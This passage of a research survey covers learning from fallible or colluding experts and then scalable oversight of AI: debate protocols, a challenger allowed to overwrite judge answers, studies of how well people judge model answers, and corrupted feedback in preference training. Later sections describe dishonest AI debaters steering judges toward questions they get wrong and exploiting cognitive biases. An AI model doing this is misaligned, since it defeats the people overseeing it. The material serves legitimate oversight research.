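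Braverman and colleagues argue that Angluin's worst-case teacher is too pessimistic for this setting. Suppose exactly one of a machine's 1,000 parts is faulty, and the learner must name one part in each hypothesis. The least helpful teacher only replies that the named part is fine, so the learner may need 999 counterexamples. But a wrong hypothesis is wrong about two parts, the named part and the faulty one. If the teacher picks one of these two at random as the counterexample, it reveals the faulty part half the time, so the learner needs two counterexamples on average.

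They prove a general result for *symmetric* sources of counterexamples, which would choose counterexamples the same way if the hypothesis and the target were swapped. Random counterexamples are symmetric, and so is a source that always gives the simplest one. With such a source, the expected number of counterexamples for any finite concept class is at most proportional to the class's *Littlestone dimension*. This is the largest number of yes/no questions, each chosen after seeing the previous answers, for which every possible sequence of answers fits some rule in the class. It is at most log₂ of the number of rules, so a class of a million rules has a Littlestone dimension of at most 19.

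Users often report that an answer is wrong without giving the right one. For a yes/no rule this makes no difference. With k possible answers, the bound grows by a factor on the order of k log k.

These results still assume that every reported mistake is real, and symmetry may not hold in practice. If the triage rule sends a healthy patient to the doctor, the doctor notices the same day, but the clinic may never hear about a sick patient the rule sent home. Most counterexamples are then healthy patients, and a rule that misses sick ones can stay in use for a long time without complaints.

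### Choosing a source for the check

The best substitute depends on what the interviewer can observe without relying on the expert's opinion.

Existing records are the easiest source of counterexamples to use. As Borchmann and colleagues point out, a program can search a database for an object that breaks a proposed implication, but showing that no such object exists is much harder. Even a large sample of records with no exceptions may be missing rare ones or ones the compilers left out.

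An experiment can produce cases that the records lack. An engineer can build the machine with an unusual combination of parts and see whether it runs, and the agent in Minecraft can try out a plan. But experiments aren't an option when a wrong guess would hurt someone, so nobody can test the triage rule by sending home patients who are likely to be seriously ill.

Formal verification comes closest to a true equivalence query, because it can cover every case at once. It works well for finite-state systems, and Borchmann and colleagues suggest using theorem provers to answer queries about mathematical objects. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026), language models inferred regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings), while a program compared each guess with the target and returned counterexamples. This feedback,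 together with prompts to reflect on mistakes and repair them, raised the success rate on the hardest problems from 3.2% to 38.1% in one collection and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another.

The program in those tests already knew the target. When the target exists only in an expert's head, a verifier has nothing to compare the hypothesis with. Liu and colleagues note that it can instead check the hypothesis against test cases or properties that the target is known to have. For instance, it could confirm that a triage rule never sends home a patient with a fever and a stiff neck. But somebody has to state that property first, and if the nurse is wrong about it, the rule will be wrong even though the proof is valid.

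For the triage rule, the most independent evidence is the patients' later diagnoses. But they arrive late, and the clinic gets them mainly for patients who saw the doctor. To find other patients the rule should have sent to the doctor, the clinic has to follow up a random sample of those it sent home.

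## Combining several experts who disagree

A second expert can supply evidence that does not come from the first expert's beliefs. How much this helps depends on whether the two experts are wrong about different things.

### When a majority does better than one expert

Suppose three nurses are each right about 80% of patients and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five nurses this rises to 94.2%, and with eleven to 98.8%. The chance of getting all four answers right in the first triage interview rises from 41% with one nurse to 64% with three and 95% with eleven.

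Like repeating a question, taking a majority vote lowers accuracy when answers are more often wrong than right. If three nurses are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time. A vote can also be less accurate than the best expert alone. If one expert is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 81.6% of the time, so the interviewer would do better to ask only the first.

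*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) compares the majority vote with a Bayesian vote, which accounts for each person's accuracy. In the example, the Bayesian vote always follows the best expert, who is right 95% of the time. That expert's answer has odds of 19 to 1 in its favour, while the other two experts together give odds of at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 against it.

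The difference grows when some people answer wrongly on purpose. If the honest people are only slightly better than chance, the majority vote works only when almost everyone is honest. For example, if honest people are right 55% of the time and the rest always lie, more than 90% of the crowd must be honest before the average answer is more often right than wrong. The Bayesian vote needs fewer honest people, since someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right. But the interviewer has to know who the liars are, and a liar who answers the audit questions correctly will get the wrong weight.

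### Shared mistakes and collusion

Now suppose the three nurses learned from the same textbook, which is wrong about 10% of patients, so all three are wrong about those patients. They make independent mistakes about the rest, and each nurse is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority of three is now right 86.9% of the time instead of 89.6%, and adding more nurses who learned from that textbook cannot raise this above 90%. If the textbook accounts for all of their mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time however many nurses vote.

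The loss of accuracy is larger for unanimous answers. When the three experts make independent mistakes, a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time. When they share the textbook, it is right only 86.2% of the time, because they always agree where the book is wrong. An interviewer who treats agreement as confirmation will be most confident about the patients the book gets wrong. Experts with different training are therefore more useful than additional experts with the same training, even if each is a little less accurate.

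A colluding group does more harm than a textbook because it can lie about every question, and if it makes up a majority, it wins every vote. If two of five nurses agree to always give the wrong answer, the majority is right only when all three honest nurses are, which is 51.2% of the time. Asking one honest nurse would be much better if the interviewer knew which ones were honest. With two colluders among eleven nurses, the majority is right 91.4% of the time, which is about as good as asking three honest nurses alone.

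One common defence is to drop people who often disagree with the rest. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a project in which eight crowd workers labelled each Reddit submission. Several prolific workers were labelling without reading, although all had approval ratings of at least 98%. The paper explains that many requesters accept bad work because they fear reprisals on review sites. The researchers compared each worker's labels with the majority of the other seven, removed the labels of anyone who agreed less than 25% of the time, and had others redo the work. Later they admitted only workers who had agreed with the majority at least half the time over 20 or more labels.

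This catches careless people, because their answers are scattered. It relies on most of the others being honest and competent, so if a majority colluded, it would expel the honest workers. The 25% threshold does at least protect an expert who has noticed the mistake in the textbook, since dissenting on one question in ten lowers their agreement with the others only slightly.

### Experts who each know part of the subject

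Often no single expert covers the whole subject. In *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration*, Hanika and Zumbrägel (2017) work out what a group of specialists can establish together. In attribute exploration, a program proposes rules and a single expert confirms or refutes them. Hanika and Zumbrägel replace this expert with a *consortium*, in which each member knows only some of the attributes and can judge only rules about those.

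In their example, the objects are a ball (round and flexible), a sphere (round) and a doughnut (flexible and edible, but treated as not round). Alice can judge roundness and flexibility, Bob flexibility and edibility, and Carol roundness and edibility. The only rule that holds is "everything edible is flexible", and only Bob can confirm it.

Any member who knows all the attributes in a rule can refute it with one counterexample. If Alice says that something can be round without being flexible, she refutes the rule "round things are flexible", even if she can't tell whether the thing is edible. A member's yes to a rule is conclusive only if they would know of every possible exception in their field. Hanika and Zumbrägel call such a member a *local expert*. A *local pre-expert* may say yes only because they can't think of an exception, so their yes is provisional.

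No member can judge "everything flexible and edible is round", because nobody knows all three attributes. If the rule doesn't follow from others that the group has confirmed, the program has to leave it open. The group might still refute it if the members name their examples. Bob knows that the doughnut is flexible and edible, and Carol knows that it isn't round, so together they have a counterexample. But pooling examples can never confirm a rule, since there may be other objects that nobody has mentioned.

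Hanika and Zumbrägel prove that, when no rule needs more than k conditions, a consortium of local experts can recover every possible set of rules if and only if every set of k + 1 attributes lies within some member's field. Suppose there are eight attributes and each expert knows four. For rules with one condition, every pair of attributes needs an expert who knows both, and six experts can cover all the pairs. For rules with two conditions, every set of three attributes needs an expert who knows all three, which takes at least 14 experts. An interviewer can use this test before recruiting anyone to see which rules the group will be unable to settle.

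The consortium can recover from accepting a false rule. If the members accept "no mammal lays eggs" and somebody later mentions the platypus, the program replaces the rule with a narrower one for each attribute that the platypus lacks, such as "no mammal with hooves lays eggs". The list of rules can become very long. A false counterexample is worse, because the model assumes that all counterexamples are real. If a member invents an animal that violates a true rule, the program discards the rule and cannot recover it. Hanika and Zumbrägel mention majority votes and measures of trust as possible remedies but leave them to future work.

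### Merging what experts know, or mapping where they disagree

Felde and Stumme have two methods for groups of experts, and the choice between them depends on whether the experts contradict each other. The following table describes three animals. Each cell gives Anna's answer, then Ben's.

| Animal | Venomous | Lays eggs | Has fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | no / don't know | yes / yes | no / no |
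| Platypus | don't know / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Adder | yes / yes | yes / no | no / no |

Anna and Ben each have one gap, and they contradict each other only about whether adders lay eggs. (They don't. They bear live young, but the interviewer doesn't know that.)

The first method, from *Interactive Collaborative Exploration using Incomplete Contexts* (Felde and Stumme, 2019), merges what the experts know. Where only one expert has an answer, the merged table uses that answer. The method also combines the general rules the experts have confirmed and everything that follows from those rules. It assumes that the experts never contradict each other, so it covers every cell of the table except the adder's eggs, where they disagree.

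The interviewer can send each question to all the experts at once, or ask one expert at a time and stop at the first yes or no. Asking one at a time saves the experts' time and loses no confirmed rules, though it may collect fewer counterexamples. Stopping at the first yes or no makes sense only because the model assumes that experts never give a wrong answer.

Merging is harder when each expert knows only part of a chain of rules. If Anna knows that every animal with fur gives milk, and Ben knows that every animal that gives milk has a backbone, neither can confirm alone that every animal with fur has a backbone. The interviewer has to ask Anna what follows from having fur, add giving milk to the conditions, and then ask Ben. With a chain of ten attributes and nine experts who each know one link, confirming a single rule this way can take 81 consultations.

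*Attribute Exploration with Multiple Contradicting Partial Experts* (Felde and Stumme, 2022) describes a method for experts who do contradict each other. It keeps a separate table for each expert instead of merging their answers into one. Felde and Stumme argue that without access to the truth, any way of reconciling incompatible answers discards information and adds artefacts. If the interviewer sided with Anna about the adder, for example, the merged table would imply that every animal in the collection lays eggs. The method looks for *shared implications*, the rules that hold in every expert's view. The program asks each expert which conclusions follow from a given set of attributes, and accepts only those that everyone confirms.

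| Rule | Anna | Ben | Merged table | Shared view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every animal with fur lays eggs | yes | yes | true | accepted |
| Every animal with fur is venomous | don't know | yes | true | not accepted |
| Every animal that lays eggs is venomous | no (duck) | don't know | false | not accepted |
| Every venomous animal lays eggs | yes | no (adder) | depends on the adder | not accepted |

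The shared view excludes most false rules, but it also loses many true ones. Suppose three experts each recognise a true rule 80% of the time and wrongly accept a false one 20% of the time, independently. All three will accept a false rule only 0.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% for a majority vote, but they will all accept a true rule only 51.2% of the time. If Ben shared Anna's mistake, the shared view would include the false rule "every venomous animal lays eggs".

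The program also records who rejected each rule and why, which may be more useful than the list of accepted rules. "Every animal with fur is venomous" fails only because of a gap in Anna's knowledge, so the interviewer can show her a platypus. "Every venomous animal lays eggs" fails because of a real contradiction, which somebody has to resolve by examining an adder. Felde and Stumme leave such conflicts to a separate step after the exploration. Their method can also find the rules shared by each smaller group of experts, an approach they first proposed in *Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts* (2021).

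Their worked example uses a catalogue from the German Federal Office for Information Security and treats four of its chapters as the experts. In all four, every measure that protects against both poor planning and manipulated information also protects against the disclosure of sensitive information. But two of the chapters contain no measure that protects against both of the first two threats, so the rule holds there only because nothing could violate it. An interviewer should therefore ask for an example of a shared rule as well as exceptions to it.

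### Rules that expose wrong entries

Contradictions can also be spread over several answers, no two of which conflict. Suppose one expert confirms that every animal with fur is a mammal, a second confirms that every mammal has a backbone, and a third reports an animal with fur and no backbone, without knowing whether it is a mammal. The report is consistent with each rule separately, but the three answers can't all be right. Borchmann and Ganter (2015), in *Abstract Attribute Exploration with Partial Object Descriptions*, warn that checking each counterexample against each rule is not enough. They also call it "probably unrealistic" to assume that an expert's answers will all be consistent, and that assumption is even less realistic for a group.

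In *Interactive Error Correction in Implicative Theories*, Kuznetsov and Revenko (2014) use rules to find mistakes in new entries before they affect the results. An entry that wrongly breaks a true rule removes that rule from the results, and adding correct data later does not restore it. Their method starts from a table that the interviewer trusts and looks for two kinds of mistake in the new entry: missing attributes and attributes it shouldn't have.

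In their example, the trusted table describes twelve kinds of quadrangle. A new entry has two equal angles, four equal sides and at least three sides of different lengths. The program finds the largest sets of attributes that the entry shares with any known shape, and asks whether the entry's remaining attributes are compatible with them. One question is, in effect, whether a quadrangle with two equal angles and four equal sides can have three different side lengths. It can't, so the entry is wrong, and deleting the last attribute turns it into a rhombus. Checking only for missing attributes would have led to a proposal to add three more.

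Finding the shortest complete list of rules for a table can take exponential time, but this method avoids that by checking only the rules that the new entry breaks. Its running time grows with the number of attributes and with the square of the number of known objects.

Kuznetsov and Revenko tested the method by taking entries from three public data sets and changing one, two or three attributes at random, with 1,000 trials for each combination. They counted a trial as a success only if a single question pointed to all the errors.

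| Data set | One error | Two errors | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart scans | 55% | 24% | 13% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| Chess endgames | 79% | 39% | 25% |

The criterion is strict, and an expert who corrects one error at a time might find more. Even so, the questions missed between 21% and 45% of the single errors. The method did worst on the heart scans, where the entries varied most, so it had few rules to use.

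It cannot detect a wrong entry that breaks no true rule. Suppose the trusted table covers animals in general and so far contains only the duck and the platypus, both described correctly. Anna now adds the adder as a venomous animal that lays eggs and has no fur. The only other venomous animal in the table that lays eggs is the platypus, so the program asks whether every venomous animal that lays eggs has fur. The answer is no, because many cobras lay eggs, and Anna's false entry passes. If Ben instead adds the correct entry, in which the adder does not lay eggs, the program asks two questions rather than one: whether every venomous animal lays eggs, and whether every venomous animal has fur. Both answers are no, so Ben's entry passes too.

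The method also assumes that the expert always answers these general questions correctly. The interviewer has to trust fewer answers, but each one matters more.

### When most participants may be dishonest

A dishonest majority wins any vote and can also keep its answers consistent. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) prove in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that whoever commissioned the work can still get good results from such a crowd by personally judging a limited number of cases.

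In the simplest version, n raters score the quality of n items from 0 to 1, and the requester wants to find the best β fraction of the items. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning that their scores match the requester's on average and their errors are independent. The others may do anything, including collude, and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

If α, the fraction of raters who are reliable, is below one half, the requester needs to rate some items too. The dishonest raters can copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings but shuffle the items, so that they praise a random selection just as consistently. The requester then can't tell from the raters' answers alone which group is honest. But if 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size, and the requester can tell which to believe by rating a modest sample of items.

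Finding the groups is the hard part because two raters will usually have rated no items in common. The algorithm fills in the missing ratings by searching for a table that fits the known ones and has low rank, which roughly means that many of its rows are similar. It lets each rater favour at most a fraction β of the items, so a spammer who gives top marks to half the items gains no extra influence. The requester then rates a random sample of items. The algorithm keeps the αn rows that best fit these ratings and uses the average of those rows to select items.

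Each rater scores at most k items and the requester scores k₀. The theorem requires, up to constant factors,

k ≥ 1 / (βα³ε⁴) and k₀ ≥ ln(1/(αβε)) / (βε²).

Then, with probability at least 99%, the average quality of the selected items is at most ε below that of the best possible selection. Neither number depends on n, so a million items require no more work from the requester than a hundred thousand.

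Each rater has to do far more work than the requester. If 40% of the raters are reliable and the requester wants the best fifth of the items with ε = 0.2, the formulas give about 520 judgements by the requester and 49,000 by each rater, ignoring constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues think the raters' number can probably be reduced. They say it is "tempting to hope" for a formula that would give about 115, but they don't prove it. The theorem shows that the task is possible even when most raters are dishonest, but it doesn't yet provide a practical way to run a survey.

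Reliable raters may be harsher or more lenient than the requester, provided they rank the items in roughly the same order. They may also be quite inaccurate. With yes-or-no verdicts, the guarantee still holds if each reliable rater matches the requester only 60% of the time, though the possible loss rises from ε to 6ε. But honest raters who share a misconception about which items are good don't count towards α, and if the requester shares it too, the algorithm will follow their ratings. The requester should judge last, as the algorithm specifies, so that nobody can adapt their ratings to the requester's judgements.

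*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) applies the same idea to learning a rule from labelled cases, with occasional questions to a trusted oracle. Suppose 40% of the workers are honest and wrong 10% of the time. Even if everyone else lies, only about 64% of the answers will be wrong, with 60% coming from the liars and 4% from honest mistakes. If clearly more than 64% of a large group agree on a label, wrong answers alone can't account for the agreement, so the learner can accept the label. If the vote is closer, the learner asks the oracle and removes everyone who answered wrongly.

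With two possible labels, the learner removes at least 36% of the workers who answer each such question. Dishonest workers must therefore tell the truth or soon be removed. The learner also removes honest workers who make mistakes, so it sometimes has to start again with a new pool.

*Supervised Distributed Computing* (2026) studies a supervisor who gives parts of a computation to workers, most of whom a single adversary may control. The adversary coordinates its workers and knows everything that has happened, but it cannot predict the supervisor's future random choices. An interviewer can get the same protection by choosing at random, at the last moment, which expert answers which question. The supervisor needs an upper limit on the share of adversarial workers, and can raise it if the computation fails. This is harder with human experts, because the interviewer sees no failure when most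 of them support a wrong rule.

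## Using fallible human judges to oversee AI systems

Developers of AI systems also depend on human answers that may be wrong. They ask people to judge a system's work and train the system to produce more of what the judges approve. This helps only if the judges can tell good work from bad. *Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check, usually with help from other AI systems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. Evaluating the project takes human judgement, but even an expert would find it very difficult to evaluate it all directly.

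### A procedure that consults a person

Suppose the agent has analysed interviews with 1,024 people and reports that most of them distrust their local hospital. A person could check this carefully by reading every interview, deciding whether it expresses distrust, and counting those that do. Theorists describe such a check as a procedure, M, that consults a human oracle, H. The oracle is random because a person may answer the same question differently on different days. The theory assumes that the verdict, M(H), would be trustworthy if somebody ran M in full, but that doing so would take too much human time.

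*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to reach the same verdict with far fewer human answers. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, take opposite sides, a person decides who wins, and developers train both systems to win. In the example, Alice claims that 600 interviews express distrust, and Bob says the number is wrong. Alice must split her total, say into 280 among the first 512 interviews and 320 among the rest. Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice splits that half's total the same way. After ten rounds, the person reads the one interview that remains. If a total is false, at least one of the two numbers Alice splits it into must be false too, so an honest Bob can always trace the error to one interview that Alice has misreported.

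The person has read one interview instead of 1,024. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) describes this kind of cross-examination and counts how many places in a debate the judge has to check. If the result depends on all n inputs, the judge must check at least on the order of log n places, which is still very little work.

But one human answer now decides the debate. If the person misreads ten interviews as expressing distrust, Alice can overstate the total by ten. Bob will trace the excess to one of those interviews, and the person will side with Alice. Debate can therefore be no more reliable than M(H), which already includes the person's mistakes.

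Some of the theory allows for unreliable answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) considers procedures that are K-Lipschitz, which roughly means that if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the verdict shifts by at most K times that amount. This limits the effect of a judge who is slightly unreliable about everything, but not of one who is confidently wrong about a few questions.

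*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models the person as a verifier who may carry out a check incorrectly. In most formal models of debate, the verifier is instead an algorithm that calls on the person for a few judgements. The paper's guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, and both rates have to be supplied for each application.

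### Letting the challenger overwrite answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to deal with confident mistakes. He assumes that the person has a probability of at most ε of being wrong on a question drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions the person gets wrong.

The debate is now asymmetric. Alice defends a claim, and Bob, the challenger, tries to defeat it. Bob first chooses a set of questions, subject to two rules:

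- Whenever the debate reaches a question in his set, he may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.
- A question drawn from μ may fall in his set with a probability of at most ε.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors, wherever Bob puts them.

If ε = 1% and μ gives every interview the same probability, Bob may overwrite 10 of the 1,024 answers. A majority is 513 interviews. If the person would find distrust in 600 interviews, Bob can lower the count only to 590, and Alice's claim stands. If the person would find it in 520, Bob can lower the count to 510, and the claim fails. Alice therefore needs the person to find distrust in at least 523 interviews.

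Like the adversary in a malicious membership query, Bob can change answers, but his limit is a fraction of the answers instead of the error budget ℓ. Unlike that adversary, he can be useful, because if the person has misread ten interviews, he can substitute the correct answers and defeat a false claim. But he can also substitute wrong ones, so a claim that fails may still be true. The judge, unlike a learner that recovers from lies, has no reliable way to tell which answers were wrong. The protocol therefore rejects every claim that an ε-fraction of wrong answers could have produced.

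This favours claims with highly redundant support. A majority vote over 600 answers can give the same result after losing ten of them, but a chain of twenty steps that each need a human answer fails if Bob overwrites one.

If the debaters have limited computing power, as real systems do, Bob can use only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. Irving's intuition is that theorists can still prove something meaningful in that case, but he says so "not with confidence".

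### Storing the choice in a snapshot

Bob could easily write down ten interviews. In a realistic debate, however, the possible questions are far too numerous to list, so he cannot write down which ones he would overwrite. Irving's solution is to let a copy of Bob stand in for the list:

1. Give Bob the claim, then save a snapshot of his state. Call the snapshot Cliff.
2. To find out whether a question is in Bob's set, ask Cliff. Reset him to the saved state before each question, so that earlier questions cannot influence his answer.
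3. Draw many questions from μ and check that Cliff rejects at most a fraction ε of them.
4. Hold the debate. Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

The third step takes no human time, because only Cliff has to answer. With 10,000 sampled questions, a Cliff who rejects 1% would reject about 100 and a Cliff who rejects 2% would reject about 200, so the organisers can easily tell the two apart. Alice and Bob both develop from the saved state, so they also know what Cliff will do.

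Cliff has to decide what to reject before he sees Alice's argument, and this problem is unsolved. If she could defend the claim in a thousand different ways, he has to prepare for all of them with a single allowance. Choosing as the debate proceeds would be easier, but Irving does not know how to do this because different branches of an argument can lead to the same questions.

Suppose Alice supports the two parts of a claim with different interviews. Bob could give half of his allowance to each part and postpone the details until the debate reached that part. If both parts rely on the same interviews, an answer he overwrites for one part also changes the evidence for the other, so he can no longer divide the allowance between them.

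### One per cent of which questions?

The protocol also needs a choice of μ, and using the distribution of ordinary questions can be badly misleading. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10,000 out of a million ordinary questions, or 1%. If the debaters learn which topics confuse the judge, and 70% of the questions that reach the judge come from those 10,000, then the judge is wrong about 70% of the questions in debates. The error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%, so an audit of those questions would not reveal the problem.

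The judge's error rate in debates is at most kε if steering is limited so that no question comes up in debates more than k times as often as it does under μ. In this example k is 70, so the error rate can be as high as 70%. To guarantee a rate below 5%, k would have to be below 5. But debate saves time by concentrating on the disputed point. In the debate about the hospital, the one interview that the person reads comes up 1,024 times as often as it would if interviews were picked at random.

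Angluin's algorithm encountered the nurse's false belief about patients with few symptoms by accident, but training can make debaters look for false beliefs like this one.

Irving distinguishes the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive from the one that trained debaters induce. The limit on Bob could apply to either distribution, but both options have a problem. If it applies to ordinary questions, Bob can overwrite all 10,000 of the judge's mistakes and defeat any false claim that depends on them. But he can also overwrite 70% of the answers in these debates, so true claims that depend on the same questions will fail too. If the limit applies to the questions that come up in debates, Bob can overwrite only 1% of the answers while the judge gets 70% wrong, so false claims can win.

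Developers can always determine the induced distribution from the debaters' behaviour, but they may not know the natural one. In both cases, we are still assuming that the judge is wrong at most 1% of the time. An error rate for the induced distribution would also become outdated whenever further training changed what the debaters ask.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, raised two objections in the comments on Irving's proposal. The first was that nobody can verify ε by experiment, because many of the questions people would want the human oracle to answer have no known correct answers to compare with.

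Irving replies that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes answer more accurately, which would give "some purchase on ε" if μ is also known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debates stopped making progress on a task such as AI safety research, then lower it slightly. Irving says this option "isn't amazing", but expects that developers will have to set many safety parameters this way.

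The first part works only where the larger team does not share the judge's mistakes. The second finds the largest ε that still lets useful claims through, which may be smaller than the judge's true error rate. If useful claims stop getting through once ε reaches 2%, and the judge is wrong about 3% of questions, Bob's allowance under the compromise is too small to correct all the mistakes.

Wei Dai's second objection was that Alice may be able to defend few claims. He imagined replacing the person with an oracle that correctly answers whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Suppose Alice claims that a particular program stops. Only a tiny fraction of all possible questions concern that program, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer, and Alice wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. The same limit applies on a smaller scale in the interview example. Alice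 can defend a claim about a clear majority, but she can never establish that one particular person distrusts the hospital if the only evidence is how the judge reads that interview.

Irving did not answer this objection in his reply. Query learning suggests that claims are most likely to survive when many different questions bear on them, as when the interviewer worked out the nurse's rule from many random patients. Prover-estimator debate, a newer version of debate, relies on several independent pieces of evidence for this reason. But *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that human judges' biases are highly correlated across people and over time.

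Roger Dearnaley commented that a single error rate ε leaves out too much of what researchers already know about human error. Tired judges make mostly random mistakes, while manipulated judges can err in a predictable direction. A protocol that treats both as the same 1% error rate cannot use this difference.

### How well people judge AI answers

Experiments cannot yet give a value of ε for debate, but they do show where people tend to make mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to judge answers from GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Each participant received 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first stated how likely they thought each of two possible answers was. They then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that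 the model was usually but not always correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants answered 74% correctly without the suggestions and 73% with them. The difference was not significant. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

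Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answers increased after the research even when the answers were wrong, though by less than when they were right. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Recchia and colleagues also asked experts about the suggestions for the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong. On average, the experts thought only 39% of these suggestions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

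An overall error rate does not show whether a judge who trusts the model catches its mistakes, which is the purpose of oversight. A judge who accepts all 48 answers is right 75% of the time but catches none of the twelve mistakes. As the model improves, that judge's accuracy rises, but the judge still catches none.

The same strategy may partly explain an earlier success. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model did better on a test of factual knowledge than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that participants had exchanged fewer messages on the questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6). If cross-examining the model had been what helped, one would expect the opposite. Participants could have outperformed both the model and people working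 alone simply by answering what they knew and trusting the model on the rest.

Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of help, not debates with several rounds, and the participants were not specialists. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested full debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known technologies, and people chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was equally likely to be true or false. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

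Debate helped, but individual judges were still wrong about 42% of the time. If ε were 42% in the hospital example, Bob could overwrite 430 answers, and Alice would need 943 of the 1,024 interviews on her side to prove a simple majority. The comparison is harsh, because these judges decided whole debates on unfamiliar subjects, while Irving's oracle answers smaller questions. On the other hand, the researchers chose which statements the debaters argued for. Carro and colleagues note that the results therefore describe average cases, whereas a dishonest system could look for the false claims that people are most likely to believe.

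Debaters may also influence judges by style alone. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetoric designed to exploit cognitive biases shifted people's verdicts towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

Specialists do not necessarily solve the problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of the researchers scored each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

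Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. If every comparison had a right answer and their mistakes were independent, each researcher would have been wrong about 38% of the time. Discussion did not help overall, since researchers agreed with those outside their pair 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in less than a fifth of comparisons.

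For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. The 77% is for selected clear cases, so it doesn't measure how accurately experts judge proposals in general. Nobody knows which proposals would have produced better research.

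In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and 9% because one did not know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading could fix mistakes like these. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Disagreements in the last group may have no single right answer.

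### Malicious raters in preference training

Many developers train language models on human preferences without using debate. Raters compare two outputs, and the system learns a reward function that predicts which one they will prefer. Some raters may lie to influence what it learns. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) prove how much damage an adversary can do by flipping some of these choices while the system is learning.

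They measure the damage by *regret*, the total amount by which the system falls short of the best possible behaviour over the whole training run. To take risk into account, they score behaviour by its average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Leaving out logarithmic factors and smaller terms, their bound on regret is proportional to

(d/κ) · √(K/α) + dC/(κα).

Here K is the number of rounds, C is the amount of corrupted feedback, and d is the number of features that determine the reward, while κ depends on how strongly differences in reward affect raters' choices. The first term is present even when all raters are honest, and corruption adds the second.

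If the number of malicious choices, C, is fixed, its contribution to the bound on average regret shrinks towards zero as training continues. If 1% of all choices are malicious, C grows with K and the bound never reaches zero. Putting more weight on avoiding the worst outcomes, which means using a smaller α, makes the system more sensitive to liars. With α = 0.1, the second term of the bound, which contains C, is ten times as large as with α = 1, while the first is only about three times as large. At α = 0.1, ignoring constants, about 32 flipped choices in 10,000 rounds would make the two terms equal.

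The bound assumes that a known set of features determines the reward. It also treats honest raters' preferences as the standard, so if they all prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the system will learn that preference.

### Which assumptions carry over

The theorems about unreliable experts rest on five assumptions that oversight meets to very different degrees.

| Assumption | What the theorems require | What happens in oversight |
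|---|---|---|
| Known concept class | The learner knows in advance which rules are possible | True for narrow tasks such as counting interviews. Nobody has a complete list of the forms that good research or safe behaviour could take |
| Fixed target | All correct answers fit one rule | Usually true for questions of fact. In the study by Baig and colleagues, about a fifth of disagreements came from what researchers valued |
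| Small error budget | At most ℓ cases get a wrong answer | Irving uses a fraction ε instead. Nobody has shown that it is small for the questions debaters choose |
| Reliable check | Someone can find a case that the hypothesis gets wrong | Tests and proofs can do this for much of programming and mathematics, but not for a judgement about how a future AI system will behave |
| Honest learner | The learner asks questions in order to find the target | Training may reward the system for approval, whether or not it is right |

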